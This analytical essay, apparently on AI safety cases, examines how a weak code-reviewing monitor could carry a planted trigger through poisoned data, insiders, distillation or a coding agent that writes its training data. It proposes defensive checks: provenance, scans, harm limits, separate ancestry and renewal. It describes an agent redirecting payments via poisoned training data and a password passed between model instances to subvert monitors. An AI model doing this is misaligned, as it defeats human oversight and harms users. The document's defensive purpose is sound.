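An attacker can poison web text without access to the developer's computers. NIST, the US standards institute, describes one method in its catalogue of attacks (Vassilev et al., 2025). The publisher of a training set may distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, and an attacker can then buy some of the listed domains and change their content. If the publisher also provides a hash of each page, developers can discard any page that has changed. Hashes don't protect against pages the attacker poisoned before the publisher listed them.

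A planter on the open web has little control over the result, though. A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a simple behaviour, but the planter can't know which models will be trained on them or whether any of those models will review code. A contractor who labels the company's own data, by contrast, knows what the monitor is for.

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, advises buyers to ask the base model's developer to account for its data sources and certify that the training data contained nothing it knew to be compromised. The certificate is worth having, if only because it gives the developer a reason to check the data. But a developer who missed poisoned data could sign it in good faith, and one who planted the behaviour would presumably sign it too.

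The company has more control over its labels. It can have two people label each change independently and record who gave which label, which should catch most false labels. But a planter may not need false labels. In what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies the training examples and somebody else labels them honestly. Makers of malware detectors face this problem because they train on files that anyone can submit, and a company that trains its monitor on code from public projects would too. Clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned examples, so checking the labels at least makes the planter's job harder.

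An insider with access to the training run can plant a behaviour without changing the data. The NIST catalogue covers attacks that alter the training code, the design of the network, or the random numbers used in training. A data manifest, which lists everything in the training set with its hashes, would still be accurate after such an attack, so it would not reveal the planted behaviour. NIST calls designing models that can withstand this kind of supply-chain attack "a critical open problem".

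### When another AI system is the planter

Balesni and colleagues give a worked example in which an AI agent writes training data for a model that will copy invoice details into spreadsheets. The agent alters the payment details in a small share of the data so that the trained model will send some payments to an account the agent controls. The hypothetical developer simulates this and finds that the agent succeeds about half the time when told to try.

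Only the agent schemes here, and it might no longer be running by the time the money goes missing. To exclude this route, a developer needs evidence about every AI system, as well as every person, that handled the training data.

For the code-reviewing company, the most obvious source of a planted behaviour is the coding agent that the monitor watches. Engineers with a strong agent will be tempted to have it write example code changes, label old ones or tidy up the training scripts, and each of these jobs would let the agent influence the model meant to check it. Barrett and colleagues' rule for RobotCorp is that the coding agent must not have written or modified the tools that produce evidence for the safety case. The rule would prevent this influence if the company also applied it to the monitor's training data.

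The company can enforce such a rule only if its records distinguish the agent's work from that of the engineer whose account it uses. The NSA recommends that whoever changes a dataset sign the change, but this achieves little if agents sign under their users' identities. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes signatures that tie a model to the automated process that produced it, rather than to a person. The company could likewise give each agent its own identity.

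### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Small models are often trained by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher model. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, mention that the makers of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 use distillation to improve their smaller models. A company might download a model like these to build a monitor, and the model's record would be incomplete without its teacher's record.

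Reading the teacher's outputs may not be enough to discover what the student will learn from them. The best-known evidence is a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat. It goes as follows:

1. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves a certain animal, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
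2. They throw out any answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without telling it about the animal.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names the teacher's favourite animal, although it saw only numbers from the teacher. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In an open Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, they found it for only four animals. Nief and colleagues produced it for several more. For example, training on 10,000 number lists from a teacher that favoured wolves raised the share of the student's answers mentioning a wolf from 8.9% to 50.4%.

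The teacher and the student had to share a base model for the effect to occur. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that it fell almost to zero when a Qwen model learned from data generated by GPT-4o. They also found that a related kind of transfer works between model families, and that it survived all eleven data-cleaning methods they tried. Choosing an unrelated teacher is therefore sensible, but it isn't a complete safeguard.

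Nief and colleagues regard subliminal learning as fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights, a cheap and common method called LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the prompt. The wolf model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% without them. But this is not very reassuring for the company, which would probably give its monitor the same instructions in training and in use, and might well choose LoRA to save money.

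A behaviour with a trigger seems to pass from teacher to student much less easily than a general preference, such as a favourite animal. Mansurov and colleagues trained two teacher models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to refuse any request that contained a trigger. Each teacher then taught a student of its own size and a smaller one from the same family, using ordinary requests. Some students learned to imitate the teacher's written answers, and others to match the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. Of the four triggers tested, the table covers only the one that passed on best, and shows how often the students refused requests containing it.

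| Student | Before distillation | After imitating written answers | After matching full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

None of the students had seen an example of the planted behaviour. The difference probably arises because a planted behaviour hardly changes what the teacher writes when the trigger is absent, so the student can learn almost nothing about it from the written answers. The full probabilities contain far more information, and evidently some of it concerned the trigger. The smaller students inherited less of the behaviour, but still a good deal. They were also different base models from their teachers, so the condition that Cloud and colleagues found does not seem to protect students that learn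 from full probabilities.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result. The teacher learned to prefer destructive actions when a trigger phrase was present. Its first choice was destructive in 18% to 64% of tests with the phrase, depending on the training run, and in 6% to 12% without it. The students' behaviour changed by at most one percentage point. The researchers warn that the teacher had learned the behaviour rather weakly, so the result may not apply to conditional behaviours in general. Students did pick up an unconditional preference for destructive actions from their teacher, even after a second model had screened the data for anything destructive.

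The risk of a monitor picking up a trigger therefore depends heavily on how it learns from the larger model. If the larger model labels each code change "safe" or "suspicious", the monitor learns only from those written labels. If the monitor learns to reproduce the larger model's exact probability that a change is suspicious, the method is closer to the one that passed on the trigger, although one probability contains much less information than probabilities for a whole vocabulary. None of these experiments tested a monitor trained in either way.

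More simply, if the trigger appears in some of the changes that the larger model is given to label, that model will label them safe, and the monitor will learn the exception from ordinary examples. The company should at least record which model produced its labels and what instructions that model had, since *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that both affect the traits a student model picks up.

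### What each record proves

**Signatures.** A digital signature on a model proves that the files haven't changed since the holder of a particular key signed them. NVIDIA says it signs its own models by listing all the files with a hash of each, then putting a single signature on the whole bundle, so that nobody can swap one file unnoticed. The company using the monitor could sign it this way when testing finishes, and set its servers to refuse anything that doesn't match. That would close the last route in the first table to anyone who can't also get the key or tamper with the servers.

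Signing is especially useful because the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it, as OpenSSF, an industry body for open-source security, points out. But a signature can't show that the model was clean when somebody signed it. Similarly, hashes and signatures verify a dataset against its source but cannot reveal changes that somebody made before publication, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that New Zealand's cyber security agency, NCSC-NZ, issued in 2026 with several foreign counterparts.

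**Build records and manifests.** Google (2023) acknowledged that signing "cannot answer every question" about a model, and recommended adding a record in the SLSA format, which software developers use to document how they built a program. Platforms that support the format produce a signed record of the build process and all its inputs. Google (2025) still described signatures as a first step towards trust in models, and called a model "an uninspectable collection of weights". OpenSSF plans to include training data sources in its signature format but has not yet done so.

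A proposal by Sharif, submitted to the body that sets internet standards, would have the developer sign the finished weights and a single code calculated from the whole training set. The developer could not later change its account of the data unnoticed. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's claim that this data produced these weights, and the proposal leaves checks on the model's behaviour to other methods.

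The most direct way to check such a claim is to train the model again. If an independent party starts with the same data, code, settings and random numbers and ends up with identical weights, the listed ingredients are enough to explain the model. But training involves randomness that makes verification difficult, as NIST points out, so two untampered runs may produce slightly different weights. The company could compare the two models' scores instead, but scores on ordinary tests would not expose a rare trigger that only one model had.

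Because the monitor is small, the company can afford to fine-tune it twice. A second team could do the second run on separate computers, which would make it much harder for a single insider to interfere with both. Repeating the base model's training would cost far more and require the maker's data. In either case, an exact repeat would reproduce any poison in the data.

**Tests for particular documents.** Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's outputs whether a particular document was in its training data. NIST treats this technique, called membership inference, mainly as a threat to privacy. A company that had heard of a poisoned document could use it to check whether its base model was trained on that document. But the company wants to rule out all harmful documents, and it can't test for ones it has never heard of.

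**Access logs.** The NSA recommends recording changes to data in a signed, append-only ledger, so that nobody can quietly rewrite or delete an entry. It also advises organisations to protect data against insiders from the moment they take it in. For the stages the company runs itself, this ledger is probably the most valuable record. If it is complete and only three engineers could change the training run, the company has to decide whether to trust those three people rather than everyone who works there. The ledger would also help after an attack, because investigators can sometimes trace a planted behaviour to the training examples that caused it, and could then look up who added them.

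If the company knows who supplied which labels, it can run a further check before any attack. NCSC-NZ suggests training several models on different parts of the data and investigating when their outputs differ. With five labelling contractors, the company could train five monitors, each without one contractor's labels. If one contractor had planted a behaviour, four of the monitors would clear a marked change and the fifth probably wouldn't, so the disagreement would expose the change even to an engineer who didn't know the trigger. Training and running five monitors is affordable if they are small. The check would fail if contractors worked together, or if the behaviour was already in the base model that all five monitors share.

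None of these records covers every route. Draganov and colleagues conclude from their failed attempts to clean poisoned data that developers need provenance and audits of both whole datasets and the finished model. Their own audits sometimes revealed that something was wrong, though less often when the behaviour had a trigger.

### Documented cases outside the laboratory

Poisoning attacks have happened, but NIST thinks they are difficult because the attacker needs some control over training. Its catalogue gives three examples. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, and Microsoft took it down within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that it would let other malicious messages through. In the third case, people submitted many slightly different versions of a piece of ransomware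 to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, and as a result all ransomware in that family was misclassified.

The NCSC-NZ guidance adds that hostile actors are already poisoning AI training data and that several organisations have been victims, but it doesn't name any. It also reports that people keep uploading malicious model files to popular sharing sites. These files contain ordinary malware that runs when somebody loads the model, which is a different problem from a learned behaviour. A company can largely avoid this malware by using file formats that can't contain programs.

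None of these cases involved a monitor of another AI system, and there seems to be no well-documented case outside research of somebody planting a trigger in such a monitor. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the victims of a planted behaviour that worked would have little reason to look for it. The closest precedents are the attacks on Gmail and VirusTotal, in which the attackers wanted a system that flags harmful material to miss some of it.

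Tay, the Gmail filter and VirusTotal's classifier all kept learning from material sent by outsiders. A code-reviewing monitor would be exposed in the same way if the company regularly retrained it on recent code changes, especially if every change the monitor had cleared was treated as an example of safe code. The NSA advises developers to verify a system again whenever new data or user feedback goes into it, so even good records for last year's monitor do not cover the one the company retrained this month.

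## What must a sound argument add?

The company's argument fails at step 5, the claim that a monitor unable to scheme is not working against its users. The company can replace that step with claims about planted behaviours and support those claims with separate evidence. The strength of evidence needed depends on how large the risk from planted behaviours is compared with the other risks.

### Adding up the risks

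Suppose the harm in question is a disastrous code change that reaches the product because the monitor gave it a low score. The monitor might do this because it is scheming, because somebody planted a behaviour in it, or because it made an ordinary mistake. The total risk is then at most:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm by scheming) + P(planted) × P(trigger appears, if planted) × P(harm, if it fires) + P(harm by ordinary error)

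"Planted" means the monitor contains a planted behaviour, whoever put it there. "Ordinary error" covers everything else, including bad behaviours that nobody intended. The formula is an example of the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

Under the union bound, the events can overlap as long as every harm belongs to at least one term, whereas Barrett and colleagues needed every harm in the RobotCorp case to belong to exactly one branch. If a monitor schemes in pursuit of a planted goal, the company can count the resulting harm twice. The total will then be a little too high, which is safer than too low.

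A poor score on tests of scheming reasoning limits only the first term, apart from making a planted goal less dangerous.

Anthropic has published hypothetical sketches of safety cases for models much more capable than a small monitor. In one sketch, the developer monitors a strong model with weaker ones that nobody seriously suspects of strategic manipulation, and treats the probability of sabotage by the weaker models as "negligible". That is reasonable for the first term, but the sketch includes no separate reason to think the second is negligible. Another sketch covers poisoned training data, but only in the strong model. Anthropic says that none of the sketches fully succeeds, so the omission is better read as a common habit of thought than as a mistake in a finished argument.

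It makes sense to treat planted behaviours as a security problem and have a security team deal with them in a separate safety case, because people who study scheming have no special skill at vetting contractors or guarding servers. But before anyone calls the monitor trusted, somebody has to write that safety case, make sure it covers the monitor, and add its figure to the total.

A security team could easily fail to protect the monitor from tampering. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends ways for the US government and AI developers to protect models from tampering. The recommendations cover only the most advanced general-purpose models, to avoid burdening smaller projects that pose little risk. That limit is sensible for regulation, but a security team that copied it would protect the coding agent and not the monitor, because the company deliberately chose a weak model as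 the monitor.

### A worked example

Suppose the period is three months, as in the RobotCorp case, and the tests of scheming reasoning went very well. The company puts the chance that its monitor is secretly capable at 1 in 20,000, as in the earlier calculation, and the chance that such a monitor would scheme and cause a disaster at 1 in 50. The scheming term is then 1 in a million, or 10^-6.

For the second term, suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the monitor contains a planted behaviour. If it does, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the trigger appears during the three months, and a 1 in 10 chance of disaster if the behaviour fires. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* still lists as a research question whether planted behaviours survive the training that turns a model into a safety classifier. The second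 term is:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 10^-4

That is a hundred times the risk from scheming. If the company spent another year on tests and eliminated the scheming risk, the combined risk would fall by about 1%. The RobotCorp case allows a risk of 1 in 20,000 for all harm that involves human malice. A monitor with these figures would carry twice that risk if a person who meant harm had planted the behaviour.

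The company can estimate the third term by testing the monitor on ordinary bad code. If the term is 1 in 100, the monitor is unreliable, and the company should fix that before worrying about triggers. But this estimate can't cover planted behaviours. According to Anthropic's sketches, if a model used to grade tests is deceptive 1% of the time, it can change the results by at most 1%, which may be acceptable. That reasoning works for an average over many tests, but a code monitor can do all its damage by clearing a single change, which the planter chooses.

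### Is the risk too small to matter?

Perhaps 1 in 100 is far too high, given the lack of documented cases and the practical difficulties a planter would face. According to Forethought's research agenda on data poisoning, these attacks could be catastrophic only when AI is much more capable than it is today.

For the second term to be as small as the first in this example, though, the chance of a planted behaviour would have to be 1 in 10,000. Anyone who says the risk is too small to matter beside scheming is claiming roughly this, and needs a reason to believe it. By the rule of three, a clean track record would be enough only if it covered about 30,000 similar monitors, each examined by a method that would have found a planted behaviour, and nobody has such a record.

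The lack of known cases also does little to support the argument. Victims of sabotage are reluctant to admit that someone compromised their systems, as Banerjee points out, and attackers have no reason to disclose what they did.

One reported case outside the laboratory involves a language model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which later let users get past the model's safety restrictions. The account they cite is partly Pliny's own, and R1 was not serving as a monitor. But if the account is right, one person with no inside access planted a behaviour in a leading model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, adds that people can already train open-weight models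 to have secret loyalties that tests of the models' outputs do not reveal.

Forethought may well be right that catastrophe requires much more capable AI, but that AI doesn't have to be the monitor. As a company gives its coding agent more access and more important work, a single change that the monitor wrongly clears can do more damage, even if the monitor stays the same.

### Who would supply the trigger?

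A planted behaviour does nothing until its trigger appears, so it is useless to anyone who doesn't know the trigger. Trusted monitors are meant to guard against a strong agent that schemes. If a stranger planted the behaviour by poisoning some web pages two years ago, the agent has no way of knowing what to write to get its code past the monitor. For this threat, 1 in 10 may be much too high an estimate of the chance that the trigger appears.

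The objection is weaker if the planter has access to the company. A contractor who labels code changes may also submit some. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional Chinese operation against an American coding model, in which the intelligence service already has people inside many Western companies who could place a passphrase in selected files. In the main version, nobody needs to supply a trigger, because the model responds to ordinary signs that it is working on American software. Their compromised model writes code rather than reviewing it, but a monitor could have either kind of trigger.

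The agent might also know the trigger because the same person tampered with both models, or because both learned from the same poisoned material. Forethought considers an attack in which a password subverts monitoring models that might otherwise report the attack, and one instance of a model passes the password to another. If the agent in the worked example knew the trigger and was inclined to use it, the chance of the trigger appearing might rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The second term would then be nine times as high, at 9 × 10^-4.

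So the company needs a reason to think that neither its agent nor anybody who can submit code knows a trigger for its monitor.

### Five claims to add

The company can replace step 5 with five claims. Together they could make the second term small enough to accept, though they would not prove that the monitor has no planted behaviour.

| Claim | Main evidence | What would defeat it | Effect on the worked example |
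|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled origin: only people and systems the company has reason to trust could change the monitor's data, weights or training | Records of origin, access controls, an account of the maker's process | A dishonest insider, or a stage with no record | Lowers the 1 in 100 chance of a planted behaviour |
| Search: a suitable scan found no planted behaviour | Scan results, and the scan's success rate on behaviours that other people planted | A kind of trigger that the scan cannot find | Lowers the same chance further |
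| Limited harm: one wrongly cleared change is unlikely to cause a disaster | Trials with deliberately bad changes, and checks that ignore the monitor's score | A second check that misses the same things | Lowers the 1 in 10 chance of disaster |
| Separate ancestry: the monitor has no common source with the agent it watches or with the other checks | Records of origin for all the models involved | A common base model, teacher, dataset or supplier | Keeps the chance that the trigger appears from rising |
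| Renewal: the evidence is about the monitor now in use | Dated results tied to an exact version | A change that nobody recorded | Keeps the other figures valid |

### Controlled origin

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives the best general argument for the first claim. It presents three counter-cases, which are arguments that DeepMind's conclusion does not yet follow from its evidence. The third is that tests of a finished product can't by themselves justify deploying an AI system that could cause severe harm. The developer also needs assurance about the process and the organisation that produced it. Makers of aircraft, cars, nuclear plants and medical devices already accept this requirement.

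The reviewers describe four ways in which a safety case based only on product tests can fail, any one of which would be enough to undermine confidence:

- **Changes to the product.** Developers keep updating their models, and test results for one version don't automatically apply to the next.
- **Tampering with the tests.** Unless somebody independent checks the testing equipment, a good result may come from a fault in it, or from interference by the model being tested.
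- **Pressure on the organisation.** A developer may weaken its safeguards to save money if nobody has the authority to stop it.
- **Lack of competence.** The people who run the tests may not be qualified to interpret them, or may work in a company that doesn't learn from its mistakes.

They were writing about tests of Gemini's abilities, not about triggers. But planted behaviours illustrate the point well, because evidence about a monitor's training can reveal a difference that test scores miss.

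A weak monitor is unlikely to interfere with its own tests, but a person or a stronger agent might interfere with them. If the coding agent helps write the tests, the company has the same problem as when the agent labels the training data.

The counter-case relies on practice in other industries and does not show that anyone yet knows how to assure the process of training an AI model. A careful process can also fail if the maker of the base model planted the behaviour, because excellent security would then protect that behaviour until the model reached the company. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* therefore recommends "zero-trust" control of access to training, under which nobody gets access because of their position alone, and it explicitly includes executives.

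The records also have to cover where the base model and the training examples came from. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers three places where someone could tamper with an AI agent's training: the training data, the base model, and the environment in which the agent's example tasks are recorded. In the last case, the company could keep a perfect record of every example and still collect poisoned ones. Ready-made models for screening data also failed to stop the attack. These experiments involved agents that browse websites and use software tools, so the results may differ for a monitor that reads code. They are still a reason not to substitute a data filter for knowing where the data came from.

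Because the monitor is small, the company might be able to afford to train it from scratch. The company would then have to trust its own staff and its sources of text, but not the maker of a base model. Some of the text would probably still come from the public web, and the monitor might be worse at judging code than one built on a good open-weight model. That loss of performance may be worth accepting if the company is guarding something valuable.

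### A search for planted behaviours

Suppose the company has a scan that detects 80% of planted behaviours and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean monitors. Imagine 10,000 monitors like the company's, of which 100 contain a planted behaviour. The scan misses 20 of those. It also correctly passes 9,405 of the 9,900 clean monitors. If the company's monitor passes, the chance that it contains a planted behaviour is therefore:

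20 / (20 + 9,405) ≈ 0.0021, or 0.21%

The second term falls from 10^-4 to about 2 × 10^-5. That is a big improvement, though still twenty times the scheming term.

Even if the scan raises an alarm, the monitor is probably clean. The scan would flag 80 of the monitors with a planted behaviour and 495 of the clean ones, so only about 14% of alarms would be real. Small monitors are cheap to train, so the company can replace a flagged one without finding out whether the alarm was real. But if the planted behaviour is in the base model, the replacement may well have it too.

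This result depends on the 80% detection rate. If the planter prepared the monitor to evade the scan, and the detection rate for such behaviours is only 20%, a clean result lowers the chance of a planted behaviour from 1% to only 0.84%. Running more scans helps only if they miss different things. Three clean scans with the original figures would in theory bring the second term just below 10^-6, but a trigger that depends on meaning might escape all three if each searches for fixed strings.

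To measure the detection rate, the company could borrow a procedure from Anthropic's sketches. One team plants behaviours and another tries to catch them without knowing how they were planted. The planting team must explain how each behaviour could plausibly have arisen, for example through poisoned data, so that it can't win with an artificial trick. How strict this requirement should be depends on where the model came from. If the company trained the model itself, it may be fair to exclude direct edits to the weights. If it downloaded the model, somebody could already have made such edits, so the planting team should be allowed to make them too.

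Anthropic's sketches also include a more ambitious search, in which the developer first measures how many training examples it takes to plant a behaviour. It then uses dictionary learning, a method that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns called features, on enough of the training data that a planted behaviour's features should be among those it finds. If this worked, finding no planted behaviour would be much stronger evidence that there isn't one than failing to guess the trigger. But the developer needs the original training data, which the company doesn't have for its base model. Anthropic also acknowledges that the method may miss some features, and says this problem seems especially hard to solve for behaviours planted through poisoned data.

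### A limit on the harm

The company can also make it less likely that a bad change leads to disaster when the monitor clears it. Engineers could read every change to the code that handles passwords or payments, whatever score the monitor gives it. The company could make updates easy to undo and release them to a few customers first. If such measures reduced the chance that a cleared bad change leads to disaster from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, the second term would fall to about 2 × 10^-6 after a clean scan, close to the scheming term.

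The claim that the damage is limited is probably the most useful of the five, because it doesn't depend on knowing why the monitor failed. Such limits also reduce the risk from scheming and ordinary error, and they work against triggers that no scan can find.

Random checks are less effective against a planter who needs to get only one change through. If engineers read a random 5% of the changes that the monitor clears, they have a 5% chance of reading that change, but about a 64% chance of reading at least one if the planter needs to get 20 through. An engineer who reads a planted change also has to notice what is wrong with it, which is harder if the monitor's low score has already reassured them.

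A company that discovers a trigger in its monitor should also be able to withdraw and recheck every change the monitor cleared, which requires a record of those changes. The fictional RobotCorp takes a similar step when it confirms that its coding agent has schemed. It withdraws all the code the agent has contributed since the last verified version and checks it again. Barrett and colleagues admit that such measures do nothing about harm that has already happened, and that code in shipped products may need a recall.

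Banerjee and Aarne likewise accept that developers may never be certain a model is free of tampering. They recommend secure infrastructure, checks on the training data and the finished model, and real-time monitoring to catch whatever gets past those three. This is sensible for protecting a coding agent. But if a small AI model does the monitoring, that model also needs the other three protections, and a separate check to catch its failures.

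### Separate ancestry

A company that doubts its monitor might add a second one and let a change through only if both give it a low score. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a planted behaviour, and these chances are independent, the chance that both do is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

The real position would be better still, because two unrelated planters would probably choose different triggers, and a bad change would need both.

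Now suppose that the company built both monitors from the same open-weight model, and that any planted behaviour would be in that model. If one monitor has it, the other almost certainly does too, with the same trigger. The chance that both are compromised is close to 1 in 100, so the second monitor adds almost no protection against planted behaviours. It may still catch some of the first one's ordinary mistakes, which could give the company a false sense of security.

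Even a small common risk can dominate. Let c be the chance of a planted behaviour in the shared base model, and s the chance that somebody plants one in each monitor separately. Then:

P(both compromised) ≈ c + s²

If only a tenth of the original 1 in 100 risk comes from the base model, c is 0.001 and s is about 0.009. The chance that both are compromised is then about 0.0011, eleven times what it would be if the monitors were independent. Fine-tuning might help by removing the behaviour from one monitor and leaving it in the other, but the company can't assume that it will.

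*Lessons from External Review* raises a similar concern that many copies of a strong model with the same weights can all fail in the same way. Ten copies of a monitor therefore provide little more protection from a trigger than one copy.

Ordinary tests are a poor guide to whether two monitors are independent. In the RobotCorp case, Barrett and colleagues want evidence that the company's code-checking tools don't all miss the same faults, and they warn against assuming that tools are diverse because somebody chose them to be. Measuring this overlap is worthwhile for ordinary errors, but two monitors could make different mistakes on ordinary code and still share a response to a trigger that none of the test code contains. The company therefore needs to compare the monitors' origins as well as their mistakes.

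The same applies to the monitor and the agent it watches. The two should not share a base model or a teacher, and neither should have written training data for the other. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that governments buy AI from several vendors and obtain evaluation tools independently of the systems they evaluate. This is good advice, but different vendors may have built on the same open-weight model or trained on the same poisoned web pages. Complete independence may not be possible, so the company should at least find out what its models have in common and include that risk in its estimate.

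### Renewal after every change

The reviewers' point about updates applies to all the evidence so far, because the next round of training could add a planted behaviour. If each monthly retraining has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of adding one, the chance that at least one is added within a year is about 1.2%. In the worked example, a year of routine updates would add slightly more risk than the company started with, unless some of the retraining also removed earlier planted behaviours.

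Barrett and colleagues have a good rule for such changes in the RobotCorp case. They tie the evidence to a particular model version, the software around it and its permissions. If any of these changes, the coding agent can still propose code, but it can't add code to the product until the new arrangement has passed the tests again. A company could likewise run a retrained monitor alongside the old one and ignore the new monitor's scores until it has passed. The evidence for a monitor should also be tied to its training data and base model, because a change to either could introduce a trigger even if the software and permissions stay the same.

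Some changes outside the monitor matter just as much. If the company replaces its coding agent with one descended from the monitor's base model, the claim of separate ancestry becomes false. The claim about limited harm may also become false if the company starts using the monitor to guard something more valuable. *Lessons from External Review* recommends that developers state in advance how long a safety case should hold and what would make it invalid. The company could write down which changes invalidate which claims, so that it doesn't have to repeat everything after each change.

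### Are weak models special?

One objection is that no component could meet these demands. Compilers and code libraries can contain backdoors, a strong AI monitor can have a trigger, and a human reviewer can take a bribe. On this view, singling out weak models would be unfair and might lead a company to replace a weak monitor with something worse.

This is largely right. A similar term belongs in the sum for every component, and a company should not demand certainty about its monitor while installing other software without scrutiny. A strong monitor would have the same kind of second term and a larger scheming term. If the two monitors have equally good records and catch the same number of bad changes, the weak one is the better choice.

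A planted behaviour is harder to find in a model than in ordinary software, and a monitor decides which changes no human will read. In Anthropic's sketches, the developer uses weaker models to watch a strong model, to interpret its internal features and to look for deception in its private reasoning. If one weak model did all three jobs, a single trigger could affect all of them.

The comparison with other components doesn't restore step 5 either. A company decides whether to trust a code library by looking at who wrote it, who can change it, and what would happen if it failed, not by judging whether it is too simple to plot against the company. The company should ask the same things about a weak monitor.
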